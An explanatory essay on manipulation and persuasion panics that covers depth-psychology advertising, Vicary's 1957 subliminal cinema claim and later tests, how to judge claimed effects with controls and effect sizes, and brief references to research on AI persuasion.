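# Real and imagined AI manipulation: what the history of persuasion panics shows

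## What manipulation means and what would show that it worked

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, or by misleading them. Since the 1950s the public has heard several claims that someone has found a powerful new way to do it. Critics first accused advertisers of using psychoanalytic interviews to find buyers' unconscious motives, a practice called depth psychology or motivation research. Soon afterwards, people became alarmed about subliminal messages, which are too brief, faint or masked to notice. In the 2010s the worry was psychological targeting, which matches social media advertisements to a person's personality, and since then it has been conversational AI. The evidence behind these claims ranges from none to experiments with thousands of participants.

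Claims of hidden influence are hard to refute by asking people whether they were affected. If a technique works without its target noticing, the target would report no effect even if there was one. Asking people is an equally poor way to confirm an effect. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed the hidden message "Call Now" 352 times during a television programme. Nobody called, but almost half of the roughly 500 viewers who wrote in claimed to have become hungry or thirsty during the show, as Vokey recounts in *Subliminal Messages* (2013). They had presumably heard of a supposed cinema trial in which hidden messages sold popcorn and Coca-Cola. Testing a claim of hidden influence therefore means comparing people who received the message with similar people who did not.

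### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out definitions that were written for AI systems but also suit older techniques. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind. The paper treats persuasion, coercion and exploitation as forms of influence. Persuasion tries to shape a belief or action in a way the other person can, at least in theory, resist. Coercion removes that possibility with "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

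Persuasion can be rational or manipulative, depending on how it works. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Plenty of manipulation involves no deception, since one person can exploit another's guilt or fear without saying anything untrue.

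Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum holds that it does. But the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are almost impossible to miss, and people still call them manipulative. A stricter definition, on which manipulation must bypass deliberation altogether, would include subliminal advertising if it worked as people commonly imagine, but would exclude nearly every everyday tactic. A usable definition has to cover both open pressure that impairs reasoning and influence that escapes notice.

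Even with good definitions, manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. An experiment that records only whether the client exercises more cannot show which part of the talk caused the change. Much of the research on AI persuasion has this limitation, because a change of mind is far easier to measure than what caused it.

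The same paper distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the influence itself, when it bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. On many accounts, this wrongs the person whatever happens next. Outcome harm comes from the consequences. A client whom the coach shames into exercising may end up healthier, and so suffer process harm but no outcome harm. Honest argument can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone accepts good evidence that a meal is nutritious and serves it to a child, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

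### Five questions about any claimed technique

A claim that some technique manipulates people bundles together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to ask:

1. Did anyone use the technique?
2. Could the message register with the people who received it?
3. Did it change what they believed or did, compared with a proper control group?
4. How large and lasting is the effect outside the laboratory, and how many people does it reach?
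5. Did it subvert their reasoning, and did it leave them worse off?

Suppose a supermarket chain hides a whisper, "buy soup", beneath the music in its shops. Audio engineers find the whisper on a recording leaked by an employee, which shows that the chain used the technique. Shoppers may still be unable to detect the whisper over the noise of trolleys and freezers. Even if tests show that they can, soup sales may not rise, because people can detect an instruction without obeying it. If a careful trial does find extra sales, the gain could fade within a week or appear only in a few very quiet shops. And if the gain lasts, a shopper who already wanted soup and needed reminding has lost little, but one who bought it only because the whisper bypassed her judgement has suffered a process harm, even if she enjoys the soup.

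The most common mistake in popular accounts is to assume that a technique works because someone used it, an inference Vokey calls fallacious in the case of subliminal messages. The makers of the film *Mad Max* inserted a brief close-up of a biker's impossibly widened eyes just before a crash. This is good evidence that they expected it to heighten the scene, but the scene might have been just as frightening without it. Research on AI draws a similar distinction between propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much an interaction changes people compared with a control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

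### What people can register without knowing it

A guessing task can test whether a faint message registers at all. *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) reports one of the earliest, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow ran on themselves. They wanted to know whether there is a smallest difference between two pressures that a person can perceive. If there is, answers about smaller differences should be wrong as often as right.

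In Peirce and Jastrow's experiment, one man rested a fingertip against the beam of an adapted post-office scale. The other, behind a screen, either increased the pressure slightly and then reduced it, or did the reverse. The subject said which had happened and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Peirce rated his confidence 0 on 706 of his 1,125 trials. He was right on 436 of those, or 62 per cent, compared with the 353 or so expected by chance. When Jastrow rated his confidence 0, he was right 70 per cent of the time in one series and 67 per cent in another.

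Psychologists now describe results like these with two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they perceive nothing and are only guessing. Below the objective threshold, which is usually lower, even their forced guesses are no better than chance. Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence guesses fell between the two. They also found that accuracy fell gradually toward chance as the difference between the pressures shrank, so an experimenter who reports performance "at chance" needs enough guesses to detect a slight advantage.

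For Vokey, a demonstration of subliminal influence would need a message above the objective threshold and below the subjective one. The message must also change behaviour in a way that fits its meaning and does not occur when the message is absent. He finds no compelling evidence that anything below the objective threshold affects people, which on his account rules out an effect from flashes lasting a third of a millisecond. Between the two thresholds, the well-supported effect is that people can guess slightly better than chance whether a message is present. That modest ability does not make them want what the message promotes.

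Researchers dispute the gap itself. People may say "guessing" when they have a faint impression but are reluctant to commit themselves, and a few such trials are enough to lift the score. Peirce and Jastrow had already conceded that a confidence rating of 0 meant only that the subject had noticed no preference when attending as closely as he conveniently could. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, a study of masked images, found no evidence of performance without awareness in normal observers; once its analysis allowed for how people form their ratings, the two thresholds were essentially the same. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which the subjective threshold comes later than the objective one, earlier, or together with it. The dispute makes only a limited difference to judging a commercial or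 political technique, because a large effect on behaviour is very unlikely if people cannot beat chance in a well-run guessing task, and if they can, researchers still have to measure the effect on behaviour.

### Controls and the size of an effect

Soup sells better in cold weather, so if the supermarket starts its whisper in November and compares sales with October, it will find a rise whether or not anyone registers the message. A control group deals with this. The chain plays the whisper in a randomly chosen half of its shops and the same music without it in the rest. Weather and prices then affect both halves alike, and only chance can make the groups differ at the outset. Peirce and Jastrow similarly let the colour of shuffled playing cards decide whether the pressure rose or fell first.

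Blinding keeps expectations from affecting the result. Shoppers, cashiers and the analyst who counts the soup should not know which shops have the whisper. Participants talking with a chatbot can hardly avoid knowing that they are in a conversation, so it matters a good deal what the control group does instead. A conversation can more easily outperform doing nothing than reading a one-sided written case, the comparison Akbulut and colleagues chose. Comparing it with the written case also comes closer to isolating what the conversation adds.

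A single successful experiment is weak evidence that a technique works. At the usual cut-off for statistical significance, about one in twenty tests of a useless technique will show a difference by luck, and those are the tests people hear about. Other researchers can expose many of these flukes through replication, which means repeating the experiment on new participants. Replication works best when the researchers publish their analysis plan beforehand, so that they cannot go looking for a subgroup that happened to respond.

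Then there is the matter of size. Say that 10 in every 100 shoppers buy soup in the control shops and 12 in every 100 do so in the shops with the whisper. With groups of equal size, that one result can appear in any of these forms:

| Way of stating the result | Value | Value if the whisper did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 2 | 0 |
| Relative increase | 20 per cent | 0 |
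| Odds ratio | 1.23 | 1 |
| Correlation between exposure and buying | 0.03 | 0 |

The odds ratio compares the ratio of buyers to non-buyers in the two groups, here 12 to 88 and 10 to 90. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. Someone selling the technique would quote the 20 per cent increase and a sceptic the 0.03 correlation, and both would be correct. Odds ratios are particularly easy to misread without the starting percentage. Doubling the odds takes a behaviour from 1 per cent of people to just under 2 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 67.

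The size of an effect is also separate from whether a test detects it. With 200 shoppers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more roughly half the time, so the test couldn't distinguish the whisper's effect from luck. With 10,000 in each group, the effect would be clear. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small study therefore doesn't show that a technique is useless, and a very large study can reliably detect an effect too small to matter to anyone.

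Whether a small effect matters depends partly on how many people it reaches. Two extra buyers per hundred come to 100 people if 5,000 hear the message, and to a million if 50 million do. But laboratory participants have already agreed to pay attention, while outside the laboratory somebody has to win that attention first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore covers recruitment through advertisements on Meta's platforms as well as experiments on the effects of a chatbot conversation. It also matters how long the effect lasts, because a change of opinion found one minute after a conversation may be gone by the time of an election.

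### Panics about persuasion

A persuasion panic is widespread alarm that a new technique controls people, out of proportion to the evidence at the time. It resembles what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a technology panic, in which the general population worries intensely about a new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned some 44 million radios by then, up from 6,000 in 1922. Few parents now worry about radio drama, but very similar fears have since arisen about comic books, television, video games and social media.

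Orben describes a cycle of four stages. A new technology spreads, and people connect it with an existing worry, as Americans in the 1950s connected comic books with juvenile delinquency. Politicians can win approval by voicing the concern, and they leave scientists to find answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Their answers come too late to guide policy. By then a newer technology has usually drawn attention away, and the old fear fades without being resolved. Evidence can have little influence on this process. An American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour although, in Orben's account, important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

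Most of Orben's cases concern children's health and conduct, so they fit fears about covert persuasion only loosely. Her cycle is meant to explain why alarm recurs and doesn't show whether a given alarm is justified. She expects truly harmful technologies to arrive and calls it "just a matter of time". She advises researchers to specify which use of a technology they are testing, on whom and over what period, and to report the size of the effect.

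Sociologists met the same difficulty with moral panics, the older concept on which Orben draws. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that the problem behind a panic may turn out to be serious, trivial or imaginary. The British scare about satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s appears to have been entirely delusional, although ordinary child abuse and neglect were real. Calling a reaction disproportionate requires an estimate of the threat, and that estimate can be too low. Garland contrasts panic with denial, the failure to react when a reaction is due. He cites Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet but ended up describing "a quite authentic problem that has been neglected".

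## Depth psychology in advertising, 1939 to the early 1960s

American companies were paying for motivation research, which used psychoanalytic interviews and tests, almost twenty years before the journalist Vance Packard alarmed the public about it in a best-selling 1957 book. Ernest Dichter, the field's most famous practitioner, made his name with studies of soap and cars in 1939. Nobody disputes that advertisers used these methods, but it is much harder to find out whether the methods changed what people bought.

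Companies turned to motivation research partly because ordinary surveys had failed to predict what people would buy. In *The Hidden Persuaders*, Packard (1957) describes a ketchup maker that asked people about a new bottle and found that most preferred it. When the company tried it in test markets, shoppers overwhelmingly chose the old bottle, and so did people who had favoured the new one in interviews.

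### How a study worked

Studies usually centred on depth interviews, in which the interviewer asked few direct questions and let a consumer talk, sometimes for several hours, about whatever memories and feelings the product brought up. The interviews resembled sessions with a psychiatrist, but interviewers avoided using a couch because they feared it would make people wary. Many people took part to get free samples.

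Researchers also used projective tests, in which people are shown something incomplete or ambiguous and asked to fill in the rest. In one cartoon, a man standing by his parked car searches his pockets, and his wife exclaims that this is a fine time to have lost the keys. The test-taker writes the husband's reply. Since the drawing doesn't show what he should say, researchers assumed that the reply revealed the test-taker's own feelings.

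Some tests relied on much bolder assumptions. One advertising agency showed heavy whisky drinkers portraits of people with severe psychiatric disorders, without mentioning the disorders, and asked which person they would most like to sit beside on a train. The theory was that people would choose the person whose disorder they mildly shared. The agency tested the drinkers sober and again after three drinks, and concluded that men drink heavily because they enjoy the change in their personality.

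The researchers then read the interviews and test answers for hidden meanings, wrote a report and advised the client on its advertising. By the late 1950s, Dichter's firm charged between $20,000 and $60,000 for a full study. According to the historian Daniel Horowitz in *The Birth of a Salesman*, Dichter began by listening to the client's problem and improvising ideas on the spot. If the client wanted to go on, his staff interviewed hundreds of consumers to test those ideas. This order made it easy to confirm a hunch, because hours of loose talk about soap will contain something to support almost any theory about it. Horowitz found that Dichter's conclusions often didn't match his data. Nobody can now recheck most of them, because Dichter threw away tens of thousands of interview records, probably around 1970.

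### Soap and convertibles

Dichter had trained as a psychologist in Vienna, where he ran a private psychoanalytic practice across the street from Sigmund Freud's home. He reached New York in September 1938 with his wife and 100 dollars. Two of his main teachers had opposed Freud's theories, and Horowitz concludes that Dichter presented himself as a Freudian more to get noticed than because he was one in any strict sense. He wrote to six companies that he was a young psychologist from Vienna with ideas that could help them sell more, and four replied.

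In 1939 the Compton advertising agency hired Ernest Dichter to study Ivory soap. He interviewed a hundred people by one account and several dozen by another, asking about bathing and saying little about the soap. Women told him that the Saturday-night bath was special, because you never knew what might happen afterwards. Dichter decided that a bath was a purification ritual and one of the few occasions when "the puritanical American" could caress himself or herself. The agency's new slogan was "Be Smart and Get a Fresh Start with Ivory Soap".

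Dichter later said that he had helped Ivory's makers increase their sales, but the claim comes without figures. The slogan soon disappeared, according to Schwarzkopf and Gries (2010), in *Ernest Dichter and Motivation Research*, and Compton's own research director reportedly found the study rather useless. The theme also predated Dichter's work, so even a clear rise in sales would have been hard to credit to him. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, points to an Ivory advertisement from just after the First World War in which a former soldier fondly remembers lathering himself from head to foot.

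His next study made him famous. Dichter interviewed 100 consumers for Chrysler, which was struggling to sell its Plymouth to people loyal to older brands. Convertibles made up only 2 per cent of sales, but they brought men into the showroom. A middle-aged man would lean on the convertible while he discussed the sedan he was going to buy. Dichter interpreted the convertible as a mistress and the sedan as a wife. According to Packard, Dichter urged the company to display convertibles most prominently. Dichter also found that women had a large say in which car a couple bought. He later claimed that Chrysler's advertisements in women's magazines were the first in the industry, but Horowitz found earlier ones.

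This story combines the claim that convertibles attract customers with the claim that they do so because men associate them with a mistress. A dealer could have tested the first claim by putting a convertible in the window on randomly chosen days and counting visitors and sales. The counts wouldn't have shown whether the second claim was true, but the advice to display convertibles would be just as good if men simply enjoyed looking at them.

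Historians who have written about the Plymouth study mention no such test, but they do record how it benefited the people selling advertising. Chrysler's agency won a contract worth 1.5 million dollars and gave Dichter a well-paid job, and *Time* magazine ran his picture. His organisation later took full credit for inspiring the hardtop, a car that was supposed to unite the wife and the mistress. The hardtop sold very well, which shows that people liked it, but we can't credit the study without knowing whether Detroit would have built the car anyway.

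### What Packard claimed

Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* came out in April 1957, reached the top of the *New York Times* best-seller list that August and had three million copies in print by 1975. Packard argued that persuaders were using psychiatry and the social sciences to steer people's habits and purchases, usually without their awareness and "often with impressive success". He thought the same methods were spreading to politics, fundraising and the management of employees. *The New Yorker* described the threat as an attempt to turn the American mind into "a kind of catatonic dough".

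Much of Packard's evidence for that success came from the persuaders, in interviews and trade journals. Louis Cheskin, who tested packaging in Chicago, told Packard that Cheskin's version of motivation research was "as pure a science as physics, chemistry, or biology". Cheskin had enlarged the four-leaf clover on a margarine package in three steps, and he reported that sales rose each time. He may have been right that the clover raised sales, but Packard mentions no comparison with shops that kept the old package. Salon's *Media Circus*, written after Packard's death in 1996, quotes another boast from the book, by a packaging executive who wanted a carton that "attracts and hypnotizes" the woman shopper.

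One of these stories describes something close to a real test. A psychologist at an advertising agency gave ink-blot tests to 80 smokers who were loyal to a brand. He did not know their brands, but he named them from the results "with only a few misses". A blind prediction can fail, so success would be some evidence that the method worked. But Packard heard the story from a research chief at the agency, and he gives neither the number of misses nor the number of brands. Even a perfect score would show only that different personalities prefer different cigarettes. An advertiser would still have to show that it could use this knowledge to change what people smoked.

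Packard knew that his sources exaggerated. He wrote that the researchers were "still quite a way from being infallible" and that most people in advertising did straightforward work. He devoted a chapter to the validity of their methods, in which one agency's research director admits that 20 to 30 per cent of his studies turned up nothing useful. Yet he ended the chapter by arguing that hard-headed businessmen "would not use M.R. if they had any better tool". Those businessmen could all have been wrong, and the 1954 survey Packard cites from the trade journal *Printer's Ink* found only that most of those who had tried the research liked it.

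Packard's moral objections are stronger, because several of them would hold even if the methods were useless. He objected to probing people's hidden weaknesses to exploit them, and he considered it an invasion of "the privacy of our minds". At Dichter's headquarters, observers sometimes crouched behind screens while children watched television, and hidden tape recorders picked up what the children said. Deceiving people in this way needs a justification even if the recordings don't help sell anything. But Packard's complaint that advertisers were teaching the public to be wasteful holds only if the advertising had an effect.

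### Critics inside and outside the trade

Advertising people had been arguing about motivation research for years before the public heard of it. Alfred Politz, who ran a large market-research firm built on more traditional methods, led the criticism in 1955. He said he believed in psychological probing, but that its findings needed interpretation and gullible marketers had accepted "pure unadulterated balderdash" as science. He also accused some firms of hiring unemployed actors as interviewers. One of his aides added that nobody could judge from a psychiatrist's couch how a customer would behave in a dime store. Politz's firm kept a shop where it could watch people choose. Dichter's institute dismissed the criticism as an "emotional outburst" and suggested researching the motives of critics who sold rival methods. Politz did have a business to protect, but that didn't refute his point about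 interpretation.

Wallace Wulfeck was a more neutral judge. A psychologist who worked in advertising research, he chaired a committee on the subject for the non-profit Advertising Research Foundation. Wulfeck worried about small samples. In late 1954 he said that the largest he had come across in a depth study was 200 people, and he asked whether that was enough. (Cheskin later said that he used at least 600 for a national test.)

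More interviews would not have solved the problem of interpretation. A baking company once hired both Cheskin and another leading motivation researcher to assess its trademark, a picture of a little girl. The other researcher advised dropping her because consumers neither knew her well nor believed she was real. Cheskin tested the trademark and found that hardly anyone had unfavourable associations with her. The company kept the girl, so nobody learned how dropping her would have affected sales.

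Researchers could have tested the methods, but in 1956 Wulfeck knew of only one attempt, a Columbia University study of tests in which people complete unfinished sentences. Companies that spent millions on campaigns based on motivation research would not pay to find out whether it was valid. Some practitioners were more careful. Herta Herzog, at the McCann-Erickson agency, followed 300 to 400 depth interviews with a structured questionnaire for as many as 3,000 people, then tried out the finished advertisements on selected consumers. In *Business Week*'s view, most advertisers stopped after the first, informal stage.

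Raymond Bauer, a visiting professor at Harvard Business School, doubted that anyone could control the public this way, even with better research. The Harvard Crimson's *Fear over hidden persuaders is exaggerated* (1958) reports a lecture in which he blamed the alarm on a "perpetual hope and horror" that someone will invent a means of controlling people. He said psychologists had taken over the role of witches and devils. He argued that talk about hidden motives had made consumers more aware of them and perhaps "harder to reach than ever", and that an appeal to a truly unconscious wish would usually provoke a strong defensive reaction. He thought brainwashing might work on one person if many people took part, but a single persuader probably could not do it to a large audience.

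Bauer also questioned whether the motives were irrational. He saw no reason why buying a car for status should be less rational than buying one for transport. This weakens Packard's case, because an advertisement that offers status to someone who wants it does not obviously bypass their reasoning.

The report of the lecture contains no data for Bauer's claim about resistance, and the defensive reaction he described was itself a psychological theory that needed testing. Packard had interpreted the same resistance differently, arguing that advertisers had turned to unconscious appeals because the public had grown so sceptical of ordinary ones. Even if both men were right about the scepticism, neither had shown whether the new appeals overcame it.

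### What survived

Historians of marketing have since objected that Dichter's fame gives a distorted view of motivation research, much of which owed more to sociology and anthropology than to Freud. Burleigh Gardner, a social anthropologist who ran the Chicago firm Social Research, studied how class affects what people buy. A study for the insurer State Farm found that drivers cared about price but also wanted to know that the company would support them if something went wrong, which can be understood without a theory of repressed wishes. In 1968 James Engel, who had earlier praised motivation research, was lead author of a pioneering textbook on consumer behaviour that drew on psychology, sociology and anthropology, as the motivation researchers had. The focus group came out of the same circles, although historians disagree about whether Herzog or the sociologists Robert Merton and Paul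 Lazarsfeld deserve the credit.

The modest claim behind all this work, that people often buy for reasons they do not state, has held up well. Packard collected several cases in which researchers could compare what people said with what they had done:

| Subject | What people said | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| A brewery's two beers | They drank the light over the regular by more than three to one | The brewery had for years made nine times as much regular as light to meet demand |
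| Two waiting rooms | 84 per cent of the women called the ornate room nicer | Virtually all had sat in the plain modern room until it was full |
| Personal loans | Nobody had borrowed from a loan company | All of them were in a loan company's records as borrowers |
| Kippers | They mainly disliked the taste | 40 per cent of those who said so had never tasted one |

These are trade stories, and Packard gives few details of the methods. They also mix different kinds of inaccurate answers. The borrowers surely knew they had borrowed and were embarrassed to say so, whereas people who blamed the taste of kippers may have believed their own explanation. The gap between what people said and what they did does not prove an unconscious wish in either case.

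Better evidence came from blind tests. Cheskin's institute gave housewives the same detergent in three differently coloured boxes. The housewives reported that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. In another test, 300 smokers loyal to one of three brands tried all three with the labels taped over. About 35 per cent identified their own brand, compared with the third expected from guessing. Something other than taste kept most of them loyal, and advertising is an obvious candidate. But the test can't show how much of that loyalty came from advertising, let alone from advertising based on depth interviews.

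The strong claim, that researchers could find an unconscious motive and use it to make people buy, went mostly untested. Messaris argues that this kind of claim is hard to disprove, since it is difficult to imagine what evidence would show that men do not see cars as wives or mistresses. That is true of the psychological interpretation, but the claim about sales was easy enough to test. A soap company could have run Dichter's advertisement in half of its cities and an ordinary one in the rest, then compared sales. Without such results, nobody can say that his campaigns failed. Some may well have sold more soap, perhaps because he was a gifted copywriter who spent a lot of time listening to customers, but nothing in the record suggests that they controlled anyone.

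### Who gained from the exaggeration

John Dollard, a Yale psychologist who also advised companies, complained that colleagues who promised advertisers "a mild form of omnipotence" were well received. Packard then repeated such promises in his book as a warning, which turned out to be excellent publicity. Advertising people who had read the book called Dichter from all over the country, and some assumed that he had paid Packard to write it. Dichter later wrote to thank Packard for all the work the book had brought him. His institute's revenue rose from about $750,000 in 1955 to around $1 million by the end of the decade. Packard made $350,000 from the book.

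Packard seems to have been sincerely worried, and Dichter probably believed much of what he said. But Dichter wanted clients to think his method was powerful, and Packard's warning depended on readers thinking so too. Neither had much to gain from a careful trial that found a small effect. Politz, as a competitor, had the opposite bias. Seller and critics again shared an interest in exaggeration in the 2010s, when critics of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica took its sales pitch as evidence of its power.

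No law against motivation research seems to have followed, and Packard hadn't asked for one. He wanted advertisers, public-relations firms and psychologists to write ethical codes, and he told readers that they could not be "too seriously manipulated" if they knew what was going on. A ban would also have been awkward to draft, because it would have had to outlaw long interviews or appeals to vanity. Messaris suggests that subliminal advertising, which the market researcher James Vicary announced in September 1957, also helped the industry escape. By then the industry had invested heavily in motivation research and had nothing comparable at stake in subliminal advertising. Some advertising people tried to separate the two in the public mind, and Vicary's invention was the one that drew the politicians and regulators.

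## The cinema claim of 1957 and the tests that followed

On 12 September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary told a press conference in New York that hidden messages had sharply raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He never published his data. Tests of hidden messages over the next two years found no convincing effect on what people bought or did, and in 1962 Vicary conceded that his data had been too limited to mean anything.

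Vicary came from motivation research, where he had studied how often women blinked in different shops to learn which displays interested them, as Elliston notes in *The Subliminal Scares*. His new venture, the Subliminal Projection Company, was selling a machine that flashed advertisements during films. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, which Radford (2007) quotes in *Under the Threshold*, several men had fitted it to the projector of a New Jersey cinema some months earlier. Over six weeks, 45,699 people watched films there while the machine flashed advertisements every five seconds or so, urging them to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. Each flash reportedly lasted 1/3,000 of a second. The company said that Coca-Cola sales rose by 18.1 per cent and popcorn sales by 57.7 per cent over the cinema's usual figures. The trade paper *Advertising Age* gave 57.5 per cent for popcorn,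 which many later accounts repeat.

### What the claim left out

The percentage rise the company reported means little without the figure it started from. The company referred to the cinema's usual sales but, as Saegert points out in *Advertising, Subliminal*, gave no baseline from a period with the same weather, season, days of the week and kind of audience. "Usual" might have meant sales in the previous month or in the same weeks a year earlier, and a hot spell or a popular film could have produced a rise over either.

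Vicary also reported no control condition. Later accounts identify the film as *Picnic*, which might have made people hungry by itself. To separate the effect of the messages from that of the film, he would have needed to show the same film with the machine switched off.

Vicary also did not say whose behaviour had changed. More people may have bought something, regular customers may have bought more, or Pepsi drinkers may have switched to Coke, which would benefit Coca-Cola but not the cinema. Saegert considers the result uninterpretable because Vicary did not distinguish between these possibilities. Nobody explained why popcorn sales should have risen three times as much as Coca-Cola sales.

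The attendance figure of 45,699 is possible but unconfirmed, because reports of the press conference don't give the size of the cinema. It would mean about 1,088 people a day, seven days a week, for six weeks. A cinema with 1,000 seats could manage that with two showings a day, each a little over half full, but one with 400 seats would have had to sell nine tickets in ten at three showings a day. According to Messaris, the historian Charles Acland suspects that the figure was a "wild estimate". Anyone who had counted the tickets, as such an exact number seems to imply, could presumably also have produced the snack counter's takings for the same days.

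Effects as large as the ones Vicary claimed would have been easy to demonstrate. If one cinemagoer in five normally buys popcorn, a rise of 57.5 per cent would make that nearly one in three, and a comparison of about 230 people with the machine on and 230 with it off would usually detect the difference. Detecting the smaller rise for Coca-Cola, from the same starting point, would take about 2,000 people in each group. Friends tend to buy together, so the groups would need to be somewhat larger. With 1,088 visitors a day, Vicary could still have tested both claims in a week or two by switching the machine on for a randomly chosen half of the showings.

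In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation pressed James Vicary for his data and a full description of his procedure, but he never produced a formal write-up. *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) reports that one of the most detailed published accounts of his test was an article in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren.

Psychologists were unimpressed. In 1958 three of them at the University of Michigan, McConnell, Cutler and McNeil, reviewed the subject in *The American Psychologist*. They dismissed the cinema test as vague and uncontrolled, according to Scientific American's *Don't Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958). They also pointed out that their profession's code of ethics forbade the use of psychological techniques for "devious purposes", an objection that would stand whether or not the machine sold any popcorn.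 A panel at the American Psychological Association's convention later that year saw little chance that such techniques would ever be effective, as The Straight Dope recounts in *Does subliminal advertising work?*

### A flash of 1/3,000 of a second

A film projector shows 24 frames a second, so Vicary could not have produced a flash that short by splicing a message into the film. He used a tachistoscope, which projects images very briefly, to superimpose the words on the moving picture. At one flash every five seconds, a two-hour film would contain 1,440 flashes, lasting just under half a second in total.

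Whether such a flash can register depends on its brightness as well as its length. The eye adds up light over roughly a tenth of a second, and a flash of 1/3,000 of a second fills only one three-hundredth of that time. If Vicary's words were as bright as the picture behind them, they would have brightened that part of the screen by about a third of 1 per cent, probably too little for anyone to make out against a moving film. This is a good reason to think the messages fell below the objective threshold. It isn't proof, because people can see an extremely short flash, such as a camera's, if it is bright enough, and the reports of Vicary's claim don't include the brightness of his messages.

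Walter Weir, an advertising executive who had watched a demonstration, observed that a projected word would disappear against a mostly white scene. In *Subliminal Projection*, he suggested that anyone using the technique avoid films about Mount Everest and choose one about exploring caves.

Brannon and Brock, in *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, compare the problem of subliminal persuasion to slipping vodka into someone's tonic water. An experimenter who wants the vodka to affect the drinker's performance at a video game without being tasted may find that any amount too small to taste is also too small to have an effect. A 1970 laboratory experiment on thirst used exposures of 2.7 milliseconds, about eight times as long as Vicary's.

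Television could not show an image as briefly as Vicary's machine. American sets displayed a new picture every 1/30 of a second, so a message in a single frame lasted about a hundred times as long as his flash. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that engineers at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, expected viewers to notice that something had appeared even if they couldn't read it. Vicary replied that his company had found a way round this but declined to describe it. When he demonstrated the technique to the commission in January 1958, his flashes lasted a twentieth of a second, according to Motion Picture Daily (1958). That is 150 times as long as he had said the cinema flashes lasted. Nobody in the audience saw them, presumably because the words were faint.

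A television test therefore did not repeat the cinema trial's conditions. It gave hidden messages a better chance in one respect, since a faint message lasting 1/30 of a second is more likely to register than a flash of 1/3,000 of a second. But a failure on television could not strictly refute a claim about a different machine in a dark cinema.

### The tests of 1957 to 1959

The television station WTWO in Bangor, Maine, began experimenting with subliminal messages within weeks of Vicary's press conference. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* describes a loop of 250 film frames with the words "WRITE W-TWO" on a single frame, so the message appeared about once every 11 seconds. The station showed the loop on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of one week and on Tuesday and Thursday of the next, then looked for extra letters from viewers.

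This was a better design than Vicary's because the station could compare alternate days. But a letter posted after Monday's programme might arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday, which would blur the comparison. The programmes also openly asked viewers to write in, so the hidden message could only add to a request they had already heard. After two months the station's president, Murray Carpenter, could not tell whether the message had any effect. His engineer said he could sometimes see it, so it may not have been fully subliminal.

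The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation aired its 352 hidden instructions to telephone in early 1958, during the popular Sunday-night programme *Close-Up*. The station got no calls, and Pratkanis reports that telephone use in general did not rise either. If 100,000 people were watching, the message very probably prompted no more than about one in 30,000 of them to call the station. But the instruction did not say whom to call, and a few extra calls to friends might not have shown up in total telephone use.

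The broadcaster also invited viewers to guess the message, and none of those who wrote in got it right. Many reported feeling hungry or thirsty, and Pratkanis infers that they had guessed the message was about food or drink. Nobody can tell how many would have felt that way anyway, because there were no letters from people who had watched the programme without the message. People who felt something may also have been more likely to write.

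In February 1958, about 300 broadcasters and advertising people watched a 30-minute demonstration at a conference in San Francisco. The film contained a repeated hidden advertisement for Coca-Cola. When asked in writing to guess the product, they most often named Chrysler and Wrigley's gum, and nobody named Coca-Cola, according to Television Digest (1958). This is striking because many of them must have known about the New Jersey cinema.

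The questionnaire also asked respondents how the film had made them feel. Thirty-two said they were thirsty, 52 anxious, 35 nervous and 7 "sexy", while 74 felt like walking and 13 like dancing. There was no comparison group, so the 32 thirsty people are no better evidence that the Coca-Cola message worked than the 13 who felt like dancing are of a hidden message about dancing.

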